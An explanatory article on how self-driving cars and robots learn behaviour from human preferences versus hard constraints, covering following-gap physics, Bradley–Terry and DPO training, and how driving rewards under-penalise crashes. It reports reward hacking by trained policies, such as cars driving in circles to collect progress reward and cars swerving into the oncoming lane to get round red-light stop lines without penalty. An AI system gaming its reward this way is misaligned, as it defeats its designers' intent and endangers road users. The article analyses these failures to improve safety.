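# Which behaviours robots and self-driving cars should learn from human preferences and which they should obey as constraints

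## What is the difference between learning a preference and obeying a constraint?

Robots and self-driving cars are embodied AI, meaning AI systems that act on the physical world through a body. Their developers can decide how they should behave in two broad ways. They can show people alternative behaviours, ask which is better, and train the machine on the answers. They can also set a constraint, which is a condition the machine must meet even at the expense of its other goals. Following another car along a road, for example, calls for both.

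### The gap to the car in front

The useful way to measure a following gap is in time, which is the distance divided by the speed. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a two-second gap is 60 metres and a three-second gap is 90. Some people find two seconds ample and three seconds too long, while others find two seconds alarming, and neither group is mistaken. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Preferred Following Distance as a Function of Speed* (2022) reports a study in which 24 drivers followed a lead car in a vehicle with adaptive cruise control, which uses radar or lidar to hold a preselected gap. At about 45 mph, roughly a third of the drivers thought the gap too long, and another 15% thought the same gap too short.

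Preferences also vary with driving conditions. Siebert and Wallis (2019), in *How speed and visibility influence preferred headway distances in highly automated driving*, had 35 students in a simulated self-driving car use a lever to rate following gaps from half a second to four seconds. In clear weather at 50 km/h, most were comfortable with gaps of 1.5 seconds or more. In fog or behind a truck, that rose to 2.5 seconds. At 150 km/h in clear weather, one second was enough for most.

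Physics sets a minimum for the gap between two cars. Suppose one car follows another at the same speed v and both can brake equally hard. Each needs the same distance to stop once it starts braking, but the follower starts after a delay ρ and covers a distance of v × ρ at full speed in the meantime. The gap has to be at least that long. Dividing by v gives the gap in seconds, which must be at least ρ at any speed.

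How long is the delay? For Brake's *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, the road-safety charity asked Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, which put the average driver's thinking time at 1.5 seconds. The Highway Code, the official British guide for road users, assumes 0.67. At 30 metres per second the difference is between 45 metres and 20. If the car in front brakes to a stop as hard as it can, a driver who is closer than the floor will hit it, however well that driver brakes. A computer may react faster than a person and so have a lower floor, but it still has one. Worn brakes raise it, and so does a lead car that can stop harder than the follower. (Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formulas from the company Mobileye, puts these quantities into one distance rule, which a later section works through.)

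People's sense of comfort is a poor guide to the minimum safe gap. The one-second gap that most of the students accepted at 150 km/h is shorter than an average driver's thinking time. Taieb-Maimon and Shinar (2001), in *Minimum and comfortable driving headways*, asked drivers on real roads to keep the smallest gap they considered safe, and found no significant relationship between the gap drivers chose and their braking reaction time.

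Physics sets a minimum following gap, or floor. Any time or distance beyond the floor is the safety margin, held in reserve between normal operation and harm. If the floor is 1.5 seconds, a car that follows at 2.5 seconds has a margin of one second. Passengers can reasonably disagree about how large that margin should be, but their preferences don't change the floor.

### What a learning machine works from

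A self-driving car senses, plans and acts many times a second. It turns camera, radar or lidar signals into an estimate of its situation, such as its own speed and the gap ahead. It then chooses what to do next, and the brakes, motor and steering carry out that choice. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the machine senses to what it does. The policy covers only planning in some designs and every step from camera image to steering command in others.

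A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that results from running a policy for some period, such as ten seconds of motorway driving or a whole trip. One policy produces many different trajectories because traffic differs from day to day. A requirement can apply to the average over all those trajectories or to each one.

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy by trial and error so that a number called the reward becomes large. For a following car the reward might go up with progress and down with jerky braking. Cost is a separate number that counts harm or rule-breaking, for example one unit for each second the car spends too close. (Usage varies here. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, follow the habit of control engineers and use "cost" for the whole objective that the machine should minimise. In what follows it means only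 the count of harm.)

A reward for "follows the car in front pleasantly" is hard to write down, but it can be learned from preference feedback. People watch two short trajectories and judge which is better. From many such judgments, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict how much people would like a behaviour (the next section gives the formula for fitting it). Training then uses the predicted score as the reward.

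A comparison records only which of two behaviours a person prefers. Someone who prefers a gap of 2 seconds to one of 1.8 gives the same label as someone who prefers 2 seconds to a plainly lethal 0.3. The label doesn't show where behaviour goes from less nice to unacceptable. A model can learn some of this from many comparisons, but it needs examples near the boundary, and dangerous moments are rare. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly describes learning a reward from human feedback as an error-prone way to convey safety constraints, especially those that seldom apply or apply only under certain conditions.

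### Five degrees of firmness

The rule "the car must not follow too closely" can mean several things when an engineer formalizes it. Suppose the minimum gap to the car ahead is 1.5 seconds, and we measure each trip's violation as the number of seconds the car spends below that minimum.

With a **weighted penalty**, training maximises reward minus the amount of violation multiplied by a weight the developer picks. If every second saved earns one point and every second of tailgating loses ten, a manoeuvre that saves a minute but involves four seconds of tailgating earns 60 points and loses 40, so the trained policy will tailgate. Doubling the weight would make that manoeuvre a net loss, but one that saved a minute and a half with the same four seconds of tailgating would still be a net gain. Whatever the weight, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

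Under a **limit on average cost**, training maximises reward while keeping the average cost per trip at or below a set level, say two seconds of tailgating. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, which a later section covers. A policy that exceeds the limit is ruled out, however much reward it earns. But because the limit applies only to the average, the car may tailgate for two seconds on every trip, or for 200 seconds on one trip in a hundred and not at all on the others. Averages can hide close following in human driving too. The driving-simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found mean gaps of 3.25 to 3.59 seconds, but in the drives where people followed both cars and trucks, they spent 28.3% of their car-following time at gaps under 1.5 seconds.

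**A limit on the probability of violation.** At most one trip in a thousand, for example, may include any moment below the floor. This rules out two seconds of tailgating on every trip, which the budget above allowed. It doesn't limit how bad a violation can be, because a trip counts once whether the car spends a second below the floor or half an hour.

These forms do not quite run in order of strictness. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a limit on average cost and a limit on the probability of collision are not equivalent. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out how the two relate. The chance of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. If the developer checks the gap once a second and caps the average at one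 violation per thousand trips, at most one trip in a thousand will have any violation. An average limit can therefore be the tighter of the two if it is set low enough.

It also matters whether the probability applies to each second or to the whole trip. A car that respects the floor with 99.9% probability at each second would violate it for 3.6 seconds on average during an hour-long trip. If the seconds were independent, which they are not in traffic, only about 3% of such trips would be free of violations.

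A limit on every single action must hold at each step of each trip, with certainty. It forbids even one bad second in a million trips. Brunke and colleagues place this at the top of three safety levels. Limits on probability are in the middle, and penalties and limits on averages are at the bottom, as ways of encouraging safety. Real machines often mix the levels. For example, maximum braking force is usually a hard limit, while the requirement to stay in some region of the road may be soft.

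A hard limit gives no guidance when every available action violates it. If a van cuts in 0.8 seconds ahead, the car falls below the minimum following gap through no action of its own, and it cannot restore the gap in the next instant. On its own, a limit only sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, so when none are allowed, it provides no reason to brake rather than carry on.

While developing self-driving cars at nuTonomy, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues built a method that puts rules in a strict priority order, described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranking rule it violates less. They built the method for cases where every outcome is bad. No outcome counts as infeasible, and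 in such cases the car is to "choose the least catastrophic option".

A priority order could rank avoiding collisions first, keeping the 1.5-second minimum gap second, and comfort third. After the van cuts in, the car must restore the gap as fast as it can, even if that jolts the passengers. If braking that hard would cause a truck to hit the car from behind, the car brakes more gently, because avoiding collisions outranks restoring the gap. The priority order permits the extra seconds below the minimum for the sake of something more important, while a hard limit would have forbidden them. But the priority order forbids the car from choosing arbitrarily among bad options, which the hard limit allowed.

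Under a strict priority order, a tenth of a second less below the floor outweighs any amount of discomfort, and few passengers would agree with that. Rulebooks can loosen the order where it seems excessive. According to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), giving all the rules equal rank corresponds to the usual weighted trade-off, while ranking them completely gives strict priority throughout. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) considers planners that rank safety above traffic law and law above comfort, and examines which weights would make a simple weighted sum produce the same plan as the strict order. Such weights exist for a suitable class of problems, but a developer who relies on them has to show that the chosen weights are among them.

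### Who sets it, where it comes from, and whether it bends

Arguments about preferences and constraints often treat three questions as one: who sets the requirement, whether a machine learned it from data or a person wrote it down, and whether the machine can trade it off against something else. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Driving requirements can come from many sources. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists traffic law, local culture and consumer expectation, and the car's manufacturer can set requirements too. The minimum following distance depends on physics, but someone still has to choose the reaction time and braking figures used to calculate it.

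A learned requirement can still be firm. There may be no exact formula for whether a gap is long enough on a particular surface with particular tyres. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such a condition an implicit constraint, meaning that the machine has to learn a function that checks whether an action is acceptable in a given situation. The developer can then enforce the function's answer at every step, but this guarantee is only as good as the function, because the car will also obey a limit that is wrong. Censi and colleagues suggest using driving data to learn the minimum clearance from an obstacle, so that a car adapts to local habits, while the rules that preserve safety still rank above it. Developers can also train the whole driving policy under ranked objectives, as in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where a lower objective cannot reverse a choice between two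 actions that a higher one has already settled.

A written requirement can be soft. In The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, rule 124 says drivers "MUST NOT" exceed the speed limit, while rule 126 says they "should" allow at least a two-second gap on high-speed roads, at least double that in the wet, and up to ten times as much on ice. Only the first is worded as a legal duty. Drivers treat the second as less binding, and a third of them either do not know the two-second rule or ignore it, according to The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026). The softness applies more to the exact gap than to following too closely, since police do enforce the law against tailgating as dangerous or careless driving.

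Whether a requirement should be a hard or soft constraint depends largely on the consequences of a single violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints when one violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision. It considers soft constraints appropriate when they express a preference rather than a physical limit, or when the machine can recover from a violation, such as going slightly too fast.

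The cruise control in the Federal Highway Administration's experiment combined a preference with a constraint. Such systems let the driver choose the following gap, and the researchers used the closest setting. From about 40 mph upwards, the car kept a gap of roughly 1.4 seconds. At lower speeds, where 1.4 seconds would have meant a shorter distance, it stayed about 24 metres back instead. The researchers inferred that the manufacturer had set 24 metres as the shortest distance it considered safe. Drivers who controlled the gap themselves at those low speeds were comfortable following more closely.

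## What do human preferences teach robots and cars well?

Above the minimum safe gap, following distance is largely a matter of taste, and a car can learn that taste from human preferences.

### From choices to a reward

The developer starts with a policy that can already do the task, usually because it has learned to imitate people. The policy produces several trajectories for the same scene, and a person chooses between two of them. The scene has to stay the same, or the person might be choosing between traffic conditions rather than ways of driving.

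The next step is to fit a reward model to the choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each trajectory a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose 100 passengers compare clip A, where the car keeps a two-second gap, with clip B, where it keeps a three-second gap, and 75 choose A. The formula reproduces these three-to-one odds when A scores ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B. Another 100 passengers compare B with clip C, which shows a four-second gap, and 60 choose B, so B scores ln 1.5, or about 0.4, higher than C. Adding the two differences gives A a lead of about 1.5 over C. The model therefore predicts that 82 people in 100 would prefer A to C, although nobody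 has compared them.

In practice the reward model is a neural network that computes the score from the trajectory. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, and the network can then score trajectories nobody has watched.

Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. No particular score therefore marks the point where driving becomes unacceptable. The scores also don't show why people disagreed. A 75–25 split produces the same scores whether a quarter of passengers firmly want three seconds or everyone wavers, and a policy that maximises those scores gives everyone two seconds.

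The last step is to train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy generates trajectories, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually penalise the policy for departing far from its initial behaviour. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a penalty in its general formula for refining a driving policy. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model has learned only from the kinds of trajectory that people compared. Its scores for very different behaviour are unreliable, so a policy trained to maximise them may learn behaviour that nobody would have chosen.

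Driving was among the early uses of preference learning. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, described a simulated car's reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as its speed and distance from other cars. They chose each pair of trajectories so that a person's preference between them would rule out as many weightings as possible. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network and asked people to compare clips one or two seconds long. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, a policy learned from roughly 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars, although the game's own score rewards passing them.

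### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and it rests on a piece of algebra. Suppose training maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy. The best possible policy then gives each trajectory its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

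r = β ln(π / π_ref) + a constant

where π is the trajectory's probability under the new policy and π_ref its probability under the reference. The constant is the same for every trajectory in a scene. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, the constant cancels, and the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the scores. For a pair in which a person preferred A to B, training minimises

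−ln σ( β [ ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ] )

where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), the same curve as before.

Suppose the reference policy gives clips A and B a probability of 10% each, and training raises A to 15% and lowers B to 5%. This shifts the odds threefold towards A. With β at 1, that shift corresponds to a 75% preference for A, which matches what the passengers expressed. With β at 0.1, it corresponds to only 53%, so training keeps shifting the odds towards A, and they would have to shift about 59,000-fold to reach 75%. A small β therefore lets the comparisons move the policy far from the reference policy.

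With DPO, the developer doesn't have to build a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it, a process that *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) calls complex and prone to instability. But DPO still needs good pairs, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the policy learns little from comparing two trajectories that don't differ in any way that matters to people.

### Teaching a car how to drive, not just where

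Most recent driving policies begin by imitating human drivers, and training usually penalises them for the distance between their trajectory and the human's. Yang and colleagues note that two trajectories can be equally far from the human's even though one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates for no reason. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking, where a car that ends up further forward than the human driver did may hit the vehicle ahead, while one that ends up further back is usually safe. A standard imitation error gives both mistakes the same penalty, whereas a comparison between the two trajectories would record which one is better.

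Three systems from 2025 and 2026 show what such training can do, and also how loosely researchers use the word "preference".

TrajHF aims to give a car an aggressive driving style. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built it on data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Their planner proposes four-second trajectories and was first trained on up to six million samples of ordinary driving. Moments that show a driving style were hard to find because most driving is neither aggressive nor timid, and labelling by hand proved inefficient. Instead, they found relevant situations using moments when a human had taken over from the automated system, sorted into six classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving.

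TrajHF trains on these clips without fitting a Bradley–Terry model. For each scene, the planner generates eight trajectories, and those closer to what the aggressive driver did get a higher reward. Training then favours the trajectories that scored above the group's average. TrajHF uses human comparisons only for testing. Five professional annotators judged pairs of trajectories in the 199 scenes where the original planner had strayed furthest from the intended style, without knowing which planner had produced which. They judged that the retrained planner's trajectory fit the style at least as well as the original's in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a planner trained by plain imitation of the same clips. Both figures count ties as successes, so the share of outright wins may be much lower.

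Li and colleagues needed people for this test because measuring distance from the human's drive was not enough. A planner that overtakes a cyclist slightly faster than the human did can be some metres off, and so can one that never overtakes. Retraining moved the planner's proposals closer to the aggressive drives on average, but it also made them less varied, and the best proposal in each set was further from the human's drive than before.

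Shang and colleagues criticise TrajHF for aligning driving style "without explicitly considering policy safety". Li and colleagues say TrajHF keeps to safety constraints, and they report a score of 93.95 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that plays a planned trajectory forward through recorded traffic. But that score appears to be for the planner before it was retrained to drive aggressively. They tested the retrained planner for closeness to human drives, variety and style, but not for collisions, so on this evidence the criticism is fair.

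DriveDPO uses preference training for safety, but it picks the preferred trajectories by formula instead of asking people to compare them. The policy chooses among 8,192 typical trajectories taken from human driving. NAVSIM scores each candidate by multiplying a mark for avoiding at-fault collisions, a mark for staying on the drivable road, and a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. The preferred trajectory in each pair does best on a mixture of this score and similarity to the human drive. The rejected one has a very low score but is otherwise the closest to the human drive. In effect, the policy learns to distinguish safe driving from dangerous driving that looks almost the same.

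The choice of pairs affected the results. The policy scored 88.8 on NAVSIM before DPO, 89.3 when the best candidate was paired with the worst, and 90.0 when it was paired with the dangerous lookalike. Human drivers scored 94.8. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 97.9 to 98.5. On Bench2Drive, a simulator in which other traffic reacts, DriveDPO had the highest success rate of the five systems compared, 30.6%, but it scored only 26.8 for comfort, while one rival scored 46.0. Comfort makes up only a sixth of the weighted average in DriveDPO's training score, and a passenger might well have weighted it differently.

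VL-DPO, from a team mostly at Waymo, gets its preferences from another AI model. A driving model takes in four seconds of traffic and proposes 12 trajectories for the next five seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts images and text, receives camera views and a top-down plot of each trajectory, analyses the hazards in the scene and picks one trajectory. That choice is paired with each of the other 11, and DPO trains the driving model on all 11 pairs.

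Xu and colleagues tested the result on 479 scenes for which human raters had already scored three trajectories each from 0 to 10. The driving model's score rose from 7.29 to 8.16, or about 12%. Most of the gain came from imitating the raters' favourite trajectories, which alone raised the score to 7.84. The rest came from Gemini's comparisons. Without the imitation step, those comparisons raised the score only to 7.44 and made the predicted positions less accurate. With it, they worked slightly better than the raters' own comparisons, which raised the score to 8.01. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because Gemini gave 11 comparisons per scene and the human ratings only three. An AI judge may therefore be a useful stand-in for raters, but most of the improvement still came from the human ratings, which were also the only check on the AI judge's quality.

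### Force, speed and the human hand

When a robot touches people, a video isn't enough for them to judge some of their preferences, because they have to feel what the robot does. One example is how hard someone has to pull on a bottle before the robot handing it over lets go. If the robot lets go too easily, it may drop the bottle, and if it holds on too long, the person has to tug.

*Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses human preferences to tune a robot arm that hands objects to someone walking past. The tuned settings are the arm's stiffness, its damping, how far ahead it predicts the person's movement, and the pull needed for release. Over 20 rounds of feedback from real handovers, an algorithm searched for the combination people liked best, using a formula close to Bradley–Terry but with a slightly different curve. In a test with eight participants,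 29 of 40 responses favoured the learned settings over random ones. This result is encouraging but modest, because random settings are a weak baseline and the 40 responses are not independent, since they came from only eight people.

The algorithm could search only within ranges that Kim and colleagues had fixed. The release threshold, for instance, had to lie between 5 and 20, and the algorithm settled on 7.1. Because of these limits, feedback could not have produced a grip that never let go. The cruise control in the Federal Highway Administration's experiment similarly limited drivers' choice of gap.

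A single setting for everyone is still a compromise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores differences in height and walking speed. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) reports that people pull on objects differently and change how they pull as they get used to the robot. It recommends adapting the grip to the person rather than relying on a fixed threshold.

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) is a simulator used to test how well a care robot serves patients whose preferences it didn't encounter in training. Its tasks include scratching an itch, brushing teeth and washing an arm. Each simulated patient has a preferred range of contact force, a preferred range of speed and a dislike of repeated poking. The researchers set these preferences and gave them to the robot as inputs, so the study tests how the robot handles new preferences, not whether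 it can learn them from people. In a deliberately hard test, a robot trained with five patients who cared a lot about speed did markedly worse with 625 others, almost entirely because it adapted poorly to their preferences. Training with more patients, or a more typical sample, narrowed the gap.

The Assistax formula also shows that a sensible description of taste can be useless as a description of harm. By default, any contact force between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons earns the full reward for force, and the reward falls along a bell curve outside that range. It is down to about 4% at 5 newtons and practically zero at both 10 and 100 newtons. The robot therefore earns much more for a gentle touch than for a firm one, but almost no more for a firm push than for a violent one.

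### Preferences as settings

A robot can also take the preference as an input. The developer trains one policy across a range of preferences, and the user selects a point in it, much as a driver selects a following gap. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) applies this to a walking humanoid, which has to follow commands but also give way when someone pushes it. With a single policy, the robot can move smoothly between holding its course rigidly and yielding.

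*GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does the same for touch, with an adjustable limit on the force a humanoid's upper body applies, set at 5 newtons for a handshake. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), the limit varied between 5 and 15 newtons during training so that one policy could hold a balloon at the low end and help a person stand up at the high end. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the arm yielded at about 10 newtons, compared with 24.6 and 51.1 newtons under two more rigid controllers.

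Nguyen and colleagues favour settings of this kind because anyone can inspect them, and changing them back takes no retraining. This matters most when the preference is wrong, and they warn that a mistaken preference about force can make a robot unsafe as well as reduce the quality of its work. A visible setting of 15 newtons is easy to question, but the same preference is much harder to find when it is spread through millions of network weights, and removing it requires retraining.

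### Why taste is a good subject

Preference learning suits overtaking style, the firmness of a handshake and following distances above the minimum. People can judge these quickly, from a clip or a single handover, and can want different things without being wrong. Yang and colleagues observe that the question in driving is often which of several workable trajectories is most appropriate, which people can answer by comparing them.

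Errors in these behaviours also do little harm. A passenger who finds a 2.5-second gap too long is mildly annoyed, and can change it. The developer can try a setting, ask people about it and try another, which is how Kim and colleagues tuned their handover. There is also usually no formula to use instead. Where one exists, as it does for how far a car travels during a 1.5-second reaction time, calculating the answer is more direct than asking people.

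These conditions can hold for one part of a behaviour and fail for another. For example, a passenger can still have a preference among gaps shorter than the safe minimum, but an error there can cause serious harm.

### What the raters miss

Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one or two seconds, while TrajHF's trajectories cover four seconds and VL-DPO's cover five. Following too closely looks fine for five seconds unless the car in front brakes. If that car brakes hard once in every 100 hours of driving, only about one five-second clip in 72,000 would show it, and a random set of 10,000 clips would probably contain none. In all the other clips, a one-second gap and a two-second gap end equally well, so the rater can judge only comfort, which is a poor guide to the minimum safe gap.

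Developers can add dangerous cases to the training data. Yang and colleagues stress that such cases are rare in recordings of good drivers and that a policy learns a great deal from them. DriveDPO gets them from a simulator. *TakeAD* (2025) gets them from moments when an expert has to take over. It first trains the policy to copy the expert's correction, then applies DPO. Both approaches make bad driving less likely but don't rule it out, and DriveDPO's collision score was still short of 100 after training.

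It also matters whose preferences count. TrajHF's annotators had to say which trajectory better fitted the requested style. In one of the examples that Li and colleagues show, the original planner stays behind some vulnerable road users while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. The retrained planner pulls out into that lane to pass them. This is more aggressive, as intended, and a passenger in a hurry may prefer it. The people being passed had no say. (A later section looks at what personalised driving styles do to collision rates.)

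VL-DPO describes a milder case, in which a jaywalking pedestrian has nearly finished crossing. The original model drives conservatively and the retrained one moves ahead more quickly, which Xu and colleagues present as better understanding of the situation. They may be right, and one scene doesn't show that the model has become bolder in general. But the ratings used to measure the model's improvement came from people judging how the car should drive, and the pedestrian might have preferred the car to wait.

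Asking pedestrians as well would help, but it would not fix the way the scores work. A Bradley–Terry score reflects how consistently people choose one trajectory over another, not how much the choice matters. If 99 raters out of 100 prefer a two-second gap to a crash, the formula puts the two ln 99 apart, or about 4.6. The passengers' mild preference for two seconds over three was worth 1.1. A policy that adds up these scores over a trip would accept a crash in return for five improvements of that size. If all 100 raters reject the crash, no finite difference fits their choices exactly, and the number the network ends up with depends on details such as when training stops. (A later section covers methods that learn a separate cost from preferences.)

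## Why is a penalty for crashing not enough?

Scores learned from comparisons can make a crash look only a few times worse than an annoying gap. Many developers try to correct this by adding a penalty for crashes to the reward by hand, as one more weighted term. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviews about 100 papers that used the driving simulator CARLA and finds that collision penalties were among the most common reward terms.

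The difficulty is the size of the penalty. Suppose a shorter following gap earns a car one point per trip by saving a little time, but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash. If the car earns 100 points for arriving and loses 100 for crashing, a crash leaves it 200 points worse off than arriving. The extra risk then lowers its average score by only 0.2 points, so training favours the shorter gap. With a penalty of 10 million points, the same risk would lower the average score by about 10,000, and training would favour the longer gap.

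### How many crashes a reward allows

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for faults in a reward. One of them works out the crash rate at which driving is worth no more than staying parked. It compares a trip that succeeds, a trip that crashes halfway, and a car that never sets off. If the crash earns least and the success most, there is some probability of success, p, at which setting off earns the same on average as staying parked:

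reward(parked) = p × reward(success) + (1 − p) × reward(crash)

The indifference point is the success rate at which driving earns the same average score as staying parked. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points for success and −100 for a crash, while staying parked earns 0. Solving 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p) gives a success rate p of one half, or one successful trip for every crash. If the crash happens halfway through its trip, the two trips cover 15 km in total. A car that crashes once every 16 km would therefore earn more than one that stays parked.

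A penalty that requires a million kilometres per crash must cancel the reward from almost 100,000 successful trips, so it has to be about 10 million points. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites roughly one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Matching those rates would take penalties of about 8 million and 250,000 points.

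### Rewards that favoured the crash

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers, and could calculate the three totals for nine of them. Seven of the nine rewards gave the drive that crashed halfway a higher total than the parked car.

One of the seven was a reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019 for a simulated roundabout. A car travelling at 5 metres per second earned almost 5 points every tenth of a second and lost 10 for a crash, so it could make up for a crash in about a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimated that a drive that crashed halfway earned about 600 points, while a parked car lost 50.

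The other two rewards ranked the outcomes correctly but allowed many crashes. One, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 point for arriving and subtracted 10 for a crash and a small amount for time. It broke even at about five successful crossings per crash, which meant one crash per 0.11 km because each crossing was about 20 metres long.

The more cautious of the two came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its crash penalty grew with the square of the speed and came to about 2,300 points at the car's average speed. But the parked car lost 120 points while the clock ran, and a successful 40-metre trip lost only 31. The reward broke even at 25 successful trips per crash, or one crash per 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix prints a smaller total for the crash, but only the larger penalty gives the published result.)

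Even the strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, would have allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

All nine rewards came from research in simulators, and one was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet road standards. They also had to assume some speeds and trip lengths. Measuring by distance makes the two better rewards look especially bad, because a real journey has long stretches between intersections, but a car that crashed at every sixth intersection would still be unacceptable.

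The same arithmetic can make a car drive into something on purpose. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait for as long as it took. But if the reward subtracts points for lost time, a long enough wait loses more points than a collision. The roundabout reward subtracted one point a second for time and 10 for a crash, so after about ten seconds, waiting would have lost more points than hitting the obstacle. A larger crash penalty lengthens the wait, but the problem remains as long as the time penalty keeps growing.

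### Reward shaping and its loopholes

Much of what matters about a drive becomes clear only at the end, so a learning system struggles to work out which of its thousands of actions helped. Researchers therefore often use reward shaping, adding small rewards along the way for behaviour they expect to be useful. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. Some rewarded overtaking, some penalised leaving the centre of the lane, and one penalised changing lanes.

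Each of these is a hint about how to drive that is bad in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In the racing game, the car stuck to the middle of the track even where another line was faster. A bonus for each second spent at a comfortable following gap would have a similar flaw, since a slower trip would collect more of it.

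A policy can sometimes earn the reward while defeating its purpose. In a standard example, a car drives in circles to collect the same reward for progress repeatedly. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning, leaves the best policy unchanged if it rewards only changes in a value assigned to each situation. A car that gains value on the way out loses it on the way back, so a full circle adds no reward. Knox and colleagues found no such guarantee in any of the eight papers with shaping that they studied closely.

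A more recent loophole let cars run red lights without a penalty. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. They used self-play, in which the same policy controls all the moving cars and learns from how they interact. The reward penalised a car for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but each line spanned only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars swerved into the oncoming lane and went around the end of the line, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected.

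They suggest also penalising cars for driving through the intersection on red, which would close that loophole. Other rules are harder to turn into a reward. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line, so they gave no reward for it. When they hid the stop lines from the policy in 63 test scenes, its yielding changed in only one of them.

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the older papers, perhaps because researchers had already removed them through tuning. All eight teams that described how they designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, because a reward tuned for one learning algorithm on one set of roads may fail elsewhere. They also warn about rewards that leave out something people care about or count the same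 harm twice, and about incomplete descriptions of the learning problem. Only one of the ten papers described the problem fully.

### Has practice improved?

Practice looked much the same three years later. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most researchers simply added up the terms for safety, progress and comfort, and that others weighted them by hand. They found no comprehensive method for validating a driving reward apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks.

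Recent reward functions still penalize crashes lightly. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Both reward functions have other terms, but in each, the reward for one arrival is larger than the penalty for one collision.

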